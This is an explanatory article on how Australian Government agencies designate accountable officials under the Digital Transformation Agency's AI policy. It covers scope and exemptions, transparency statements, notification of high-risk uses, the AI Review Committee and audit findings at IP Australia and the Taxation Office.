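# Accountable officials for AI in Australian Government agencies: the Digital Transformation Agency's standard

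## The AI policy and the agencies it binds

An accountable official answers for how an Australian Government agency carries out the *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (the AI policy). An agency may share the role among several people or give it to the chair of a committee. Federal departments and other agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth have had to fill the role since late 2024, unless they work in defence or intelligence. The AI policy covers the AI that agencies use in government work and places no duties on private companies or the public.

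The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) issues the AI policy. It advises the Australian Government on strategies, policies and standards for digital technology, including how the government invests in and buys it. Under the AI policy, agencies give the DTA the names of their accountable officials and notify it of high-risk uses of AI. The DTA publishes the standards that explain how to comply.

### The two requirements of 2024

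Ministers Katy Gallagher and Ed Husic announced the policy in *New Policy for the Use of AI in Government* on 15 August 2024, to take effect on 1 September. Agencies were already using AI. The Australian Taxation Office used it to transcribe calls to its call centre, and the agriculture department and CSIRO, the national science agency, had an AI app that helped identify pests. Joseph Brookes reported in *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*, for the news site InnovationAus, that dozens of federal AI projects had been under way in 2023 with little regard for governance frameworks.

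The policy that took effect, version 1.1, had two requirements. Within 90 days each agency had to choose its accountable official or officials and give their details to the DTA. Within six months it had to publish a transparency statement explaining in plain language how and why it uses AI, how it monitors its systems and how it protects the public from harm. The policy strongly recommended basic AI training for all staff but did not require it.

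The Digital Transformation Agency's announcement, *Responsible choices* (2024), gave each requirement a different aim. Naming officials would establish "clear accountabilities" for adopting AI, so that agencies could use it safely to raise productivity and improve decisions and services. Transparency statements were meant to protect Australians from harm by making the government's use of AI open and explainable. The DTA had run an AI taskforce with the industry department until June 2024. Lucy Poole, a general manager at the DTA, said the taskforce had shown that government needed a centralised approach to reduce risks and increase public trust.

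Public trust mattered to the DTA partly because it wanted agencies to use more AI. The DTA wrote in the policy that a lack of public trust "acts as a handbrake on adoption", as quoted in iTnews' *Gov agencies have six months to disclose how they use AI*. The accountable official was therefore meant from the start to help spread AI through government as well as to control its use.

The DTA set the period for accountable officials at 90 days from 1 September 2024, so the correct deadline is 30 November (29 days in September, 31 in October and 30 in November). The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), which audits federal bodies for Parliament, gives both 30 November and 1 December in its 2026 report on IP Australia, the agency that administers patents and trade marks. The first date is in the background chapter and the second in the chapter on governance. The ANAO does not explain the difference,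 but the dates it gives for six-month deadlines differ in the same way, with 28 February 2025 for transparency statements and 1 March 2025 for the recommended training. The later dates look like whole calendar months counted from 1 September.

### A policy, not an Act

The executive government, not Parliament, made the AI policy and can revise it without a vote, as it did in 2025. Government policies do not in themselves create legal requirements for the heads of federal bodies, according to the Department of Finance's guidance *Duties of accountable authorities and complying with government policies*, which the department prepared in consultation with the government's solicitor.

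The AI policy's legal force comes from the *Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013* (the PGPA Act), which governs how federal bodies manage public resources. The Act calls the head of a body its "accountable authority", who in a department is the secretary. This statutory position is easy to confuse with the "accountable official", a role that exists only under the AI policy.

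Section 21 of the PGPA Act obliges the accountable authority of a non-corporate Commonwealth entity, meaning a body that is legally part of the Commonwealth, to govern it in a way "not inconsistent with the policies of the Australian Government". This applies only to the duty to promote the proper use and management of public resources, so the Act does not make every line of the AI policy legally binding. The obligation falls on the head of the agency, not on the accountable official. The Department of Finance notes that an agency's founding legislation may qualify the ordinary rule where the agency's functions require independence from government, and suggests that agencies in doubt take legal advice.

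Version 2.0 of the AI policy, in force since December 2025, sets no penalty for agencies that fail to comply. Neither did the DTA's announcement of version 1.1 or the standard that accompanied it. An agency that appoints no accountable official, or appoints one late, is more likely to be questioned than punished. Some of the questions come from the DTA. According to the Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), a briefing for parliamentary budget hearings that May, the DTA is helping agencies meet the mandatory requirements and monitoring those requirements as they fall due. Other questions come from the ANAO, which checked whether IP Australia had an accountable official when it audited the agency, and reported its finding to Parliament.

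### Which agencies must comply

The PGPA Act divides federal bodies into two types. Corporate Commonwealth entities, such as CSIRO and the Reserve Bank of Australia, are bodies corporate that are legally separate from the Commonwealth. Non-corporate Commonwealth entities are legally part of the Commonwealth and include every department of state as well as smaller agencies such as IP Australia. In May 2026 the Department of Finance counted 104 non-corporate entities and 74 corporate ones.

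The AI policy is mandatory only for non-corporate entities. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025), the part of version 2.0 that deals with scope, encourages corporate entities to apply it, as version 1.1 did. The government has a stronger option under section 22 of the PGPA Act. Once the minister responsible for a policy has consulted the corporate entities concerned, the finance minister may issue a government policy order that obliges them to follow it. The DTA has relied on encouragement instead, so partners in the same project can have different obligations. The agriculture department and CSIRO are the two partners in the pest-identification app that Gallagher praised at the launch, but only the department must follow the AI policy.

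Two groups are exempt. One is the defence portfolio. The other is the national intelligence community, which includes seven bodies in full:

- the Office of National Intelligence
- the Australian Signals Directorate
- the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation
- the Australian Secret Intelligence Service
- the Australian Geospatial-Intelligence Organisation
- the Defence Intelligence Organisation
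- the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission

Four more belong to the intelligence community only for their intelligence work: the financial intelligence agency AUSTRAC, the Australian Federal Police, the Department of Home Affairs and the Department of Defence. Home Affairs must therefore comply in its other work, but the Department of Defence is fully exempt because it is in the defence portfolio. Exempt bodies may adopt parts of the policy where national security allows.

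These exemptions come from the AI policy, not the PGPA Act, under which the Department of Defence is an ordinary non-corporate entity. Brookes estimated that they excluded dozens of entities, many of them likely to use AI in high-risk ways. Accountable officials send notices to the DTA partly to give it a view of high-risk AI across the whole of government, but the exemptions leave out some of the entities most likely to use it.

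### Version 2.0 and the use case

On 12 November 2025 the government launched the *AI Plan for the Australian Public Service*, or APS AI Plan (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025), whose stated aim is "substantially increasing the use of AI in government". In *Whole of Government AI Plan released*, Gallagher (2025) promised every federal public servant access to generative AI tools, training in their use, and support from new Chief AI Officers. These officers would be senior executives who promote adoption.

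The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) published version 2.0 of the AI policy on 2 December, and it took effect on 15 December. The agency presented the new version as a response to faster adoption of AI and as one of the tasks the plan had assigned to the agency. Version 2.0 kept both of the original requirements and set no new deadline for naming an accountable official, since agencies should already have had one. *Strategy and oversight*, the part of version 2.0 on accountability, added three requirements. Each agency must set out a strategic position on adopting AI, name an owner for each in-scope use case, and keep a register of those use cases that it shares with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months. Version 2.0 also made staff training mandatory, where it had previously only been recommended.

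Most of the new work depends on the term "use case", which the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* defines as a specific application of AI to an objective or a task. The unit is the application rather than the software because one system can serve several purposes with different levels of risk. This is awkward for general-purpose assistants such as Microsoft Copilot. The DTA lets an agency register each application of the assistant separately, or treat the whole product as one complex use case if it takes the precautions appropriate to the riskiest application.

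The ANAO seems to have read the definition of "use case" more strictly than the DTA does. It found that IP Australia used the term differently from the DTA, citing the agency's decision to count Copilot as a single use case. The DTA's own text allows this for Copilot. The ANAO's practical point is still valid, because an agency that records only the product learns little about what its staff do with it.

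A use case is in scope, and so needs an owner and an entry in the register, if it meets any one of five criteria:

- its use, misuse or failure could do more than insignificant harm to people, communities, organisations or the environment, or to the collective rights of cultural groups such as First Nations peoples
- it will materially influence administrative decisions that affect any of these
- members of the public might deal with the AI directly, or feel significant effects from it, without a human reviewing what it produces
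- its design involves personal or sensitive data, or security-classified information
- the DTA has directed agencies to treat it as an elevated risk

The fourth criterion has no threshold of harm, so a tool that drafts routine letters from case files would meet it even if nobody expected the tool to hurt anyone. A use case can thus be in scope much more easily than it can be rated high-risk. That rating comes from the impact assessment that agencies must carry out on every in-scope use case. The DTA also lists areas where agencies should look with particular care, including recruitment, law enforcement, border control, health and education, but a use case in one of these areas is not automatically high-risk.

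Agencies may exclude incidental uses from the policy, such as grammar checkers and AI features in internet search. They may also exclude early experiments that do not commit the agency to anything, put anyone at risk of harm, or create a privacy or security risk. The policy applies once an agency is likely to go ahead with what it is testing.

### The standards behind the role

A companion document sets out the accountable official's job in detail. The first was the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountable officials* (the 2024 standard). The day after version 1.1 of the policy took effect, the Digital Transformation Agency (2024) described the standard as a way to help agencies comply. In December 2025 the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* (the 2025 standard) replaced it and added the use case owners and registers that version 2.0 of the policy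 had introduced.

Version 2.0 of the policy requires agencies to follow the 2025 standard when they designate their accountable officials. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI accountability* (2025), an entry in the government's catalogue of digital standards, lists the standard as mandatory for non-corporate entities. The standard has the same legal basis and exemptions as the policy.

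### Timeline

| Date | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 15 August 2024 | Ministers announce the AI policy |
| 1 September 2024 | Version 1.1 takes effect |
| 30 November 2024 | Last day for agencies to name accountable officials |
| 28 February 2025 | Last day for agencies to publish transparency statements |
| 12 November 2025 | The government launches the APS AI Plan |
| 15 December 2025 | Version 2.0 and the 2025 standard replace the earlier documents |
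| 15 June 2026 | Strategic positions on AI adoption due |
| July 2026 | Chief AI Officers due under the APS AI Plan |
| 15 December 2026 | Use case owners, registers and mandatory staff training due; agencies must have begun assessing new use cases |
| 30 April 2027 | Agencies must have dealt with use cases that were already running |

The deadline for appointing Chief AI Officers varies slightly between documents. The APS AI Plan required agencies to appoint them "by July 2026", while the Department of Finance, which collects the names, used a deadline of 30 June.

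In January 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced that everything after the strategic position would take effect in December 2026. Its *AI use case impact assessment*, which is part of the policy, sets a later deadline, the last in the table, for existing use cases that agencies have not yet assessed. Agencies have until 30 April 2027 to decide whether each one is in scope and, if it is, to take all the steps the policy requires. The extra months matter most to agencies that adopted AI early. IP Australia, for example, deployed its first AI tool in 2018 and had 30 in use by May 2026, and the ANAO found that its registers did not yet show which uses were in scope.

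## Choosing and designating the official

Each agency chooses its own accountable official. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's 2025 standard, it may give the role to one person or to the chair of a body such as a committee, or split it among several people. The standard lists the Chief Information Officer, Chief Technology Officer and Chief Data Officer as examples of existing posts that could take on the role. Agencies may also choose someone from a business or policy area, because carrying out the AI policy involves more than technology. The 2024 standard offered the same options, so the change of standards did not require any agency to replace its official.

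The standard's only test of suitability is that officials should have the "authority and influence" to drive the policy's implementation, and agencies apply this test themselves. The standard doesn't require technical knowledge or set a minimum rank, whereas a Chief AI Officer must belong to the senior executive. The requirements are stricter for owners of individual use cases, who must be familiar with Australia's AI Ethics Principles and the government's tool for assessing AI. The standard also recommends that these owners have, or can call on, the skills to identify risks, and it requires owners of high-risk use cases to be able to identify and manage risks.

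The standard does not define how much authority an accountable official needs. This loose test suits agencies that range from large departments to very small offices, but it also makes a poor choice hard to challenge, because an outsider could usually tell that an official had too little authority only after the agency had failed to carry out the policy.

### Notifying the DTA

An agency designates an official by emailing the person's contact details to the DTA. If several people share the role, it must send details for all of them. The agency does not have to explain its choice, and the standard does not provide for the DTA to approve or refuse it. Agencies had to send the first emails within 90 days of the policy's start.

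The agency must email again "when the accountable roles change". Many agencies attach the role to a post, so a new Chief Information Officer may become the accountable official without anyone making a fresh decision. On a narrow reading, the role has not changed and the agency does not have to give notice. But the DTA relies on these details to reach the agency, so it is safer to email whenever a new person takes over.

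Agencies do not have to tell the public who the official is. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements* requires agencies to give an overview of how they comply with the AI policy and to provide contact details for questions and safety concerns. It does not require the official's name or post, and a general email address and phone number would meet the contact requirement. The law firm Mallesons reached the same view of the rules in force when the first statements came out, but found in its *AI transparency in Government leaderboard* that almost all agencies identified a person or a post.

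Agencies can choose whether to identify their accountable official publicly, and some have changed what they disclose. The Australian Communications and Media Authority used to identify its Chief Information and Digital Officer as the accountable official, but it rewrote its statement in 2026 and now mentions only an unnamed official, according to *Australian Communications and Media Authority*, a page on APS AI Tracker. This website tracks changes to the statements and uses an AI model to summarise them. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet moved towards disclosure, naming Justin Keefe as its accountable official in a statement dated 1 May 2026, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet*.

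### Whom agencies chose

The transparency statements are the main public evidence of whom agencies chose. In December 2025, journalists also asked 30 departments and agencies how they planned to appoint Chief AI Officers. Several of the replies, reported in iTnews' *Federal chief AI officer roles set to go to existing APS staffers* (2025), identified the accountable official as well. These examples show the range of choices, but there are too few to tell how common each one is.

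**Data and technology chiefs.** The Australian Taxation Office chose its Chief Data Officer, according to its *ATO AI transparency statement*, published on 28 February 2025. The choice fits the office's treatment of AI as a branch of data and analytics, which the Chief Data Officer already oversees. The office also applies its existing data policies to AI. At the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the official in December 2025 was the Chief Information Officer, Andrew Smorhun. The corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, had given the role to Graham Jefferson, its senior executive for data analytics and AI.

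These officials know which systems their agencies run and can often change them directly. They may have less say over how a policy or service area uses a system's output, and much of the possible harm to the public arises from that use. They may also have chosen or built the tools whose use they are now supposed to keep within the policy. The Department of Education's official has a somewhat wider portfolio. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Education* records that by April 2026 the department had replaced Hamish McDonald with Matthew Johnston, the head of its Strategy, Data and Measurement division.

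**Two officials sharing the role.** In December 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Australian National Audit Office each had two accountable officials, the Chief Operating Officer and the Chief Information Officer. The pairing makes sense because a Chief Operating Officer usually has authority over staff, training and internal rules that a Chief Information Officer lacks, but each official may leave a task to the other.

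A written division of duties can reduce that risk, and the Digital Transformation Agency published one for its own two officials. As of 1 December 2025 these were the AI Branch Manager, Ramsey Beydoun, and the Chief Operating Officer, Tom Gilmartin. The agency's transparency statement gave the Chief Operating Officer primary responsibility for planning how to implement the policy, monitoring progress and encouraging specialised training. It made "the CTO" responsible for working with other agencies and encouraging optional measures. The two officials were jointly responsible for six other matters, including basic staff training and a culture that balances risk with innovation.

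The DTA's document has two weaknesses. It gives duties to a Chief Technology Officer, although neither of the named officials has that title. The most likely explanation is that the DTA changed one of its officials and updated the names but not the list of duties. More importantly, the list covers all eleven activities that the 2024 standard recommended to accountable officials, but it does not assign the five duties that the standard made compulsory, so it is unclear which official must report a high-risk use of AI.

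The editorial *AI “Accountable Officials” In the APS* (Social Cyber, 2025) is mainly about Chief AI Officers, but it describes a trade-off that also applies to accountable officials. An executive who adds AI to an existing job has competing priorities. Sharing the work among several people eases that problem but makes accountability less clear unless the agency defines where each role ends.

Under the standard, an agency may give the role of accountable official to the chair of a body, but not to the body itself. In December 2025, the Department of Finance had an AI Governance Committee with two accountable officials as co-chairs and senior executives from across the department as members, so only the two co-chairs were answerable. iTnews described this as giving the role to the entire committee, which is not quite what Finance told the journalists.

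The committee gives its chairs a regular way to reach divisions they do not manage, which helps them meet the "influence" part of the test. It suits a large department where many areas use AI. In a small agency, where the same few people might fill every seat, a committee would require more meetings but give the chairs little extra influence.

The Inspector-General of Aged Care is both the head of the office and its accountable official for AI, according to a statement of 1 May 2026. The statement is reproduced in ANU Cybernetics' *Office of the Inspector-General of Aged Care*, part of a tracker that began at the Australian National University. An agency head clearly has enough authority for the role. The head is also the accountable authority under the PGPA Act, so the person with the legal duty to govern consistently with government policy also answers for the AI policy.

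This arrangement is manageable because the office makes little use of AI. Staff use it to transcribe voicemail submissions and help with background research, and they check the results. The secretary of a large department would have far less time for the role and would probably delegate most of the work. Even in a small office, though, an agency whose head holds the role has nobody more senior to step in if the work falls behind.

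The Australian Office of Financial Management, which manages the government's debt, gave the role to a manager below the executive, its Manager, Data & Digital Solutions. The post appears in the office's statements of February 2026 and 12 June 2026, both preserved in ANU Cybernetics' *Australian Office of Financial Management*. A manager at this level is close to the daily use of AI and may have more time for the role than an executive. But the job could involve pressing more senior colleagues to assess a tool or stop using it, and it is harder to judge from outside whether the manager has enough authority to do that.

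The Treasury also supplies the agency's IT and determines which AI products its staff may use, so the manager is accountable for carrying out the policy but cannot choose all the tools. The Inspector-General's office has a similar arrangement with the health department. In small agencies like these, an official's influence over the department that supplies the IT may matter as much as their rank within the agency.

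The Australian Digital Health Agency also chose an official below its top executives. In October 2026 the role was held by the Branch Manager, Architecture, according to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Digital Health Agency*. The agency was not on the DTA's list of bound bodies in late 2025, so it seems to have filled the role voluntarily.

### When the role changes hands

An agency can reassign the role as freely as it first assigned it. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, did so twice within three months. APS AI Tracker's *Administrative Review Tribunal* records a move from the Chief Information Officer to the Chief Operating Officer on 3 December 2025 and a move back on 26 February 2026. These are the dates on which the tracker detected a new statement, so the tribunal may have made the decisions earlier. The tracker gives no reason for either change.

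When the role first moved, the Chief Operating Officer also took over dealing with the Tribunal's senior management committee and chief executive on AI approvals, so staff who wanted to use a new tool would have had to work through a different executive. The Tribunal also had to email the DTA about each move. If an agency forgets to do this, the DTA's requests go to someone who no longer holds the role, and nobody outside the agency is likely to notice.

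### What the transparency statements revealed

The fullest study of the statements comes from legal researchers at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S). They worked with the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees privacy and freedom of information and gave them a list of federal bodies. They published their first results in October 2025 in *Most Australian government agencies aren’t transparent about how they use AI* (Bello y Villarino, Sinclair and Weatherall, 2025). They looked for statements from 224 agencies and easily identified only 29. A deeper search produced 101 links.

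The DTA then contacted the researchers and shared its own list, which helped them to enlarge their collection to 110 statements. One member of the team read all 110, checking among other things whether each identified an accountable official and gave contact details. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, published the results in February 2026:

- 11 statements did not mention that the agency had appointed an accountable official, and eight of these came from agencies that were using AI
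- seven more mentioned an appointment but gave no further information, such as the official's post or contact details
- the remaining 92, about five in six, gave at least some information about the official

Some agencies disclosed much more than the rules required. The Australian Research Council published its official's name, phone number and email address. The Australian Law Reform Commission named its official and described their duties and internal reporting lines.

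The 11 statements that do not mention an accountable official do not prove that 11 agencies broke the rules. Some of the 110 statements came from bodies that the policy does not bind. Agencies that are bound must notify the DTA but not the public, and Weatherall and colleagues acknowledged that some might have done so without mentioning it in their statements. A compliant agency could also disclose very little. In February 2025, for example, the Australian Office of Financial Management reported that it had nominated an official to the DTA, but it did not give a name or post until a year later.

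The researchers objected that members of the public who want to ask about an agency's use of AI cannot easily contact an official the agency has not identified. They recommended that the DTA or another body check whether each statement includes a way to contact the official.

The OAIC itself had the same gap. In its statement, first published in February 2025, the office denied using AI and did not mention an accountable official. It added one only when it rewrote the statement to disclose that it was using AI. APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner* recorded the change on 23 October 2026. The AI policy requires agencies to name an official even if they do not use AI.

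### Did agencies meet the deadline?

The DTA can check compliance by comparing the agencies that have emailed it their designations with its list of agencies that must follow the policy. It published the designation of its own officials on 1 November 2024, four weeks before the deadline.

The published figures for all agencies, however, cover transparency statements, not accountable officials. Mallesons found that only 60% of the agencies required to publish a statement did so by the 28 February 2025 deadline. By November 2025 the DTA had a list of 92 bound agencies and, as Weatherall and colleagues understood it, regarded all of them as compliant. In March 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced that all 94 bound agencies had published statements, along with 20 agencies that did so voluntarily. A published statement is only weak evidence that an agency named its official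 on time, since the statement need not mention an official.

The DTA's records have also contained mistakes. In a note to its transparency standard, the DTA says "administrative issues" delayed it in telling a small number of bodies about the requirement to publish. It contacted them on 26 March 2025, almost four weeks after the deadline. They included the Australian Accounting Standards Board and the Office of the Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which both complied the next day. The note does not mention accountable officials, but if these bodies had sent in an official's details by the November 2024 deadline, the DTA should have had someone to contact. They probably missed that deadline too, and may not have known about it.

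The list that the DTA shared with the researchers wrongly included the Australian National Preventive Health Agency as a body with a transparency statement. The researchers could find neither a statement nor a website, and the government's directory showed that the agency had ceased operations in 2014.

The researchers could not find statements for 30 bodies that might be bound by the policy. That figure overstates the number of agencies in breach, because it includes corporate entities such as the Reserve Bank of Australia, which the policy only encourages to take part. The DTA has since collected the statements in a public register, as the researchers had recommended. Anyone looking for an agency's accountable official can start there, but will find the person or post only if the agency chose to identify them.

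## Carrying out the duties and reporting high-risk uses

The Digital Transformation Agency's 2025 standard gives every accountable official five compulsory duties, to which an agency may add others:

1. answer for how the agency carries out the AI policy
2. notify the DTA of high-risk use cases
3. act as the agency's contact point on AI and respond to the DTA's requests for information
4. take part in whole-of-government forums and processes on AI
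5. keep up with changing requirements

### Implementing the policy

The first duty covers everything the AI policy makes mandatory, from the transparency statement to staff training, and the official answers for meeting each deadline. The method is largely up to the agency. Officials "should" build the agency's ability to govern AI, encourage a culture that balances risk with innovation, help the agency adapt when the policy changes, and involve it in work with other agencies. The standard also lists eight activities that officials should only "consider":

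- writing an implementation plan
- monitoring and measuring progress on each requirement
- strongly encouraging use of the government's technical standard for AI, which is voluntary
- strongly encouraging extra training for staff who buy, build or deploy AI systems
- giving staff a way to seek advice about responsible use
- encouraging the policy's optional actions
- reporting to the agency's own governance bodies
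- reviewing progress regularly and giving the DTA feedback

An official who never writes an implementation plan has therefore not breached the standard, as long as the agency does what the policy requires. Some agencies track their progress in public, such as the Department of Social Services (DSS), which publishes a table with the status and due date of each mandatory requirement.

Under the policy's Digital Transformation Agency section on oversight, officials must also maintain the register of use case owners, a task that is not among the five duties listed in the standard.

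### Notifying the DTA of a high-risk use

The official sends the notification, but the risk is normally assessed by the accountable use case owner, who is responsible for one in-scope use. An agency may split ownership between a business area and a technology area, and may change the owner as the use moves from design into operation. Owners can delegate tasks to other staff.

Version 2.0 of the policy, in the Digital Transformation Agency's section on impact assessment, sets out a process that runs from design to regular review:

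1. During design, the agency checks whether the use is in scope and documents the result. If it is, the owner registers it with the accountable official.
2. The owner begins an impact assessment, using either the government's tool or an internal process that gives the same or higher risk ratings. The inherent rating measures risk before safeguards and the residual rating measures what remains after them.
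3. If the inherent rating is high, the owner reports the use to the accountable official, with the reasons for the rating, the proposed safeguards and the residual risks. The agency must also put the use under a designated board or a senior executive.
4. Before deployment, the agency completes the assessment and applies the agreed safeguards.
5. Once the agency has decided to deploy, the accountable official emails the DTA.
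6. The agency reviews the use at least every 12 months and reports the result to the board or executive.

The email should state the type of AI, its intended application, how the agency arrived at the high rating, and any sensitivities. It does not have to cover safeguards or residual risk, although the official already has both from the owner's report. Unless the official chooses to include the residual rating, the DTA learns it only from the agency's register, which it receives every six months.

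An agency can adopt a high-risk use case without waiting for the DTA to approve it or reply to the notice. Under the 2025 standard, the notification process is "not intended to prevent agencies from adopting the use case". The DTA uses the notices to develop ways of reducing risk and to keep track of high-risk AI across government. Neither the policy nor the standard sets a deadline in days for notification, so an agency could put a system into use before its official emails the DTA.

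Officials must also notify the DTA when the agency re-rates an existing use as high-risk, and when a use is no longer high-risk. Better safeguards alone should not lower the rating, because inherent risk is assessed without them. The agency would normally have to change the use itself, for example by narrowing what the system does.

Under the standard, officials send these notices by email. The National Indigenous Australians Agency (NIAA) instead plans to report high-risk uses through a "DTA Reporting Portal", so the DTA may have introduced another channel.

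### The AI Review Committee

Some high-risk uses can also go to the AI Review Committee, which advises agencies before they deploy. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced its six members on 22 June:

- Chris Fechner, chief executive of the DTA, who chairs it
- Kate Conroy, general manager of the AI Safety Institute in the industry department
- Carly Kind, the Privacy Commissioner
- Michelle McGuinness, the National Cyber Security Coordinator
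- Jo Talbot, an acting deputy commissioner at the Australian Public Service Commission
- Andrew Watson, Chief Data Officer of the Australian Taxation Office

All six work in government, as iTnews' *Government minds to dominate federal AI oversight committee* (2025) predicted. Watson holds the post that the Taxation Office designated as its accountable official in 2024, so the committee probably includes someone who has to send these notifications.

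The committee can advise on new uses that have a high residual risk rating or that an agency considers highly sensitive, complex or novel. It can also review serious AI incidents, but only after the agency has finished its own response. Its advice is not binding. The Digital Transformation Agency's *About the AI Review Committee* leaves agencies responsible for identifying, assessing, managing and monitoring their own risks.

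Notification depends on the inherent risk rating, so the official must email the DTA about a high-risk use even if safeguards bring the risk down to medium. The committee's remit depends on the residual rating and excludes such a use unless the agency considers it sensitive, complex or novel. The timing also differs, because an agency that wants advice has to approach the committee before deployment and should not rely on the notification email to start a review. Neither the 2025 standard nor the policy's section on impact assessment requires an agency to seek that advice.

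The government had earlier described a broader role for the committee. The Department of Finance's *AI in Government* (2026), a briefing for parliamentary hearings that February, said the committee would help oversee compliance and suggested it might conduct "deep dives" into emerging risks. The June announcement mentioned neither function.

### An example: ranking benefit claims

Suppose a department builds a model that ranks benefit claims by how doubtful they seem, so that staff can check the top ones before paying them. The model learns from past checks, in which staff checked casual workers unusually often. It might therefore rank honest claims from casual workers too high and delay their payments by weeks.

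Under version 1.1 of the policy, the department could rate this risk on a matrix in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*:

| Likelihood of the harm | Harm that gives a low rating | Harm that gives a medium rating | Harm that gives a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | None | Insignificant or minor | Moderate or worse |
| Likely | None | Anything up to moderate | Major or severe |
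| Possible | Insignificant | Minor or moderate | Major or severe |
| Unlikely | Insignificant or minor | Moderate or major | Severe |
| Rare | Anything up to moderate | Major or severe | None |

The department has to judge the severity of the harm and its likelihood for itself. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence rating advice* describes a minor loss of access to services as limited and reversible, with short-term barriers and extra support for the people affected. Weeks without income would be worse. If the department rates the harm "major" and the likelihood "possible", the overall risk rating is high.

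Safeguards could lower the rating. The department might remove employment patterns from the data, test the rankings for bias every month and add randomly chosen claims to the checks. If these steps make the harm "unlikely", the rating falls to medium. The guidance for version 1.1 allowed this, since it said that assessments should reflect an agency's risk controls. The department could have reached a medium rating in good faith and sent no notification. It also did not have to use the matrix, which the Digital Transformation Agency's *Enable and prepare* presented as an option.

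Under the 2025 standard, having safeguards no longer exempts an agency from the duty to notify. The model is in scope because it uses personal data, could cause more than insignificant harm and may influence decisions about payments. The department makes the heads of claims processing and data science joint owners.

Suppose their impact assessment gives a high inherent risk rating and a medium residual one. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Human-centred values*, part of the guidance on these assessments, requires them to list each medium or high inherent risk and explain how the safeguards affected the residual rating. They report the results to the accountable official, and the department puts the model under its data governance board.

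The register entry identifies the model, its purpose, its owners and their email addresses. It records the technology as machine learning and the lifecycle stage as "Discover", which changes to "Operate" when the model goes live. The entry also includes:

- a reference number
- the area of work and the pattern of use, in the categories that transparency statements use
- how fully the department has applied the technical standard
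- the criteria that brought the model into scope
- both risk ratings and the date of the latest assessment
- the dates of the last and next reviews, which only high-risk uses need

When the department decides to deploy the model, its official emails the DTA. The official might explain that a machine learning model will rank claims for manual checking, that the department rated it high risk because errors could delay income support, and that publishing the ranking factors could help people avoid checks. The committee would not normally consider the model because its residual risk rating is medium, but the department could ask for advice if it thought the use was highly sensitive.

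The board receives a review within a year. If the department later wants the model to suspend payments automatically, the owners must update the assessment, because that is a material change. If the department instead limits the model to finding claims with missing documents, and the inherent rating drops to medium, the official must notify the DTA of the downgrade.

### Contact point, forums and changes

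As the main contact, the official must respond when the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) asks for information and connect the DTA with the right part of the official's agency. The 2025 standard sets no time limit for a response. Officials must also attend government-wide forums on AI or send a delegate. By March 2026 the DTA was holding regular briefings for accountable officials, focused on improving the transparency statements of agencies actively introducing AI.

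The DTA communicates changes to the policy, but officials should also tell colleagues what each change means for the agency. In 2026, officials needed to keep track of changes to the technical standard as well as the new version of the policy. The Department of Finance reported in May that the DTA would add controls to the standard for AI agents, which can act with some autonomy.

### How the standards differ

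| Matter | 2024 standard | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Main trigger for notification | Agency identifies a new high-risk use | Agency decides to deploy a new use with a high inherent rating |
| Existing use re-rated as high-risk | Official must notify the DTA | Official must notify the DTA |
| Use no longer high-risk | No duty to notify | Official must notify the DTA |
| DTA requests for information | Official should connect the DTA with the right area | Official must respond |
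| Responsibility for use cases | Not the official's, unless the agency adds it | Each in-scope use has its own owner |
| Register of use cases | Not in the standard; the policy suggested that agencies consider one | Compulsory, and shared with the DTA every six months |

The 2025 standard is inconsistent about the main trigger for reporting to the DTA. Its opening summary keeps the 2024 wording, under which the official notifies the DTA when the agency has "identified" a new high-risk use, but its detailed instructions refer to a decision to deploy. The detailed instructions are the better guide because the policy also places the report after that decision.

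The later trigger means officials don't have to report ideas their agencies drop early, but it gives the DTA less early warning. The DTA gets no email about a high-risk use that an agency designs and then abandons, even if the reasons for abandoning it would help other agencies. The register partly fills this gap because it includes uses still at the "Discover" stage.

The 2024 standard also stated that the policy did not make accountable officials responsible for their agency's use cases. The 2025 standard omits that sentence but does not transfer the responsibility to officials. Owners are responsible for assessing and monitoring each use, and the official for the agency's overall compliance with the policy. The standard leaves open what an official should do when an owner reports a high risk with weak safeguards, and it gives the official no explicit power to stop the deployment.

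### Uses that agencies have not assessed

An official can report only the high-risk uses that the agency has found and rated. The ANAO found that 13 of IP Australia's 30 AI tools had completed and endorsed risk assessments, five had drafts and 12 had no documented assessment. IP Australia had rated 17 of the 18 assessed tools as low-risk and one, a public chatbot, as medium-risk. On those ratings, its official had no high-risk uses to report among the 18, but there was no documented basis for judging whether any of the other 12 were high-risk.

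The agency had started assessing its older tools. In August 2025 its assessment panel expected to finish in six to 12 months, but by April 2026 the agency had paused the work until it completed an internal review of AI governance. It had not begun the periodic reviews that its policy required every three to 12 months, depending on risk.

IP Australia's records were also incomplete. A stocktake of AI uses left out three that the panel had endorsed, and six commercial generative AI tools appeared in neither the stocktake nor the main inventory. Its AI policy named the Deputy Director General as the accountable official but did not define what a use case owner does or who fills the role.

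These gaps did not necessarily breach the government's policy, because the deadlines for owners, registers and existing uses had not yet passed. The ANAO judged IP Australia's use of AI in handling patents to be largely effective, and none of the agency's tools decides the outcome of an application. But IP Australia had trouble listing its tools despite eight years' experience with AI, so agencies that started later may well have the same difficulty.

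An earlier audit found similar problems at a much larger agency. The Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) counted 43 models that the tax office had built and was running in May 2024. That August, 74% of its models in production lacked a completed data ethics assessment. The tax office had too little central oversight of its AI and had not always made clear who was responsible for individual models. The audit found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for the 14 recently deployed models it examined.

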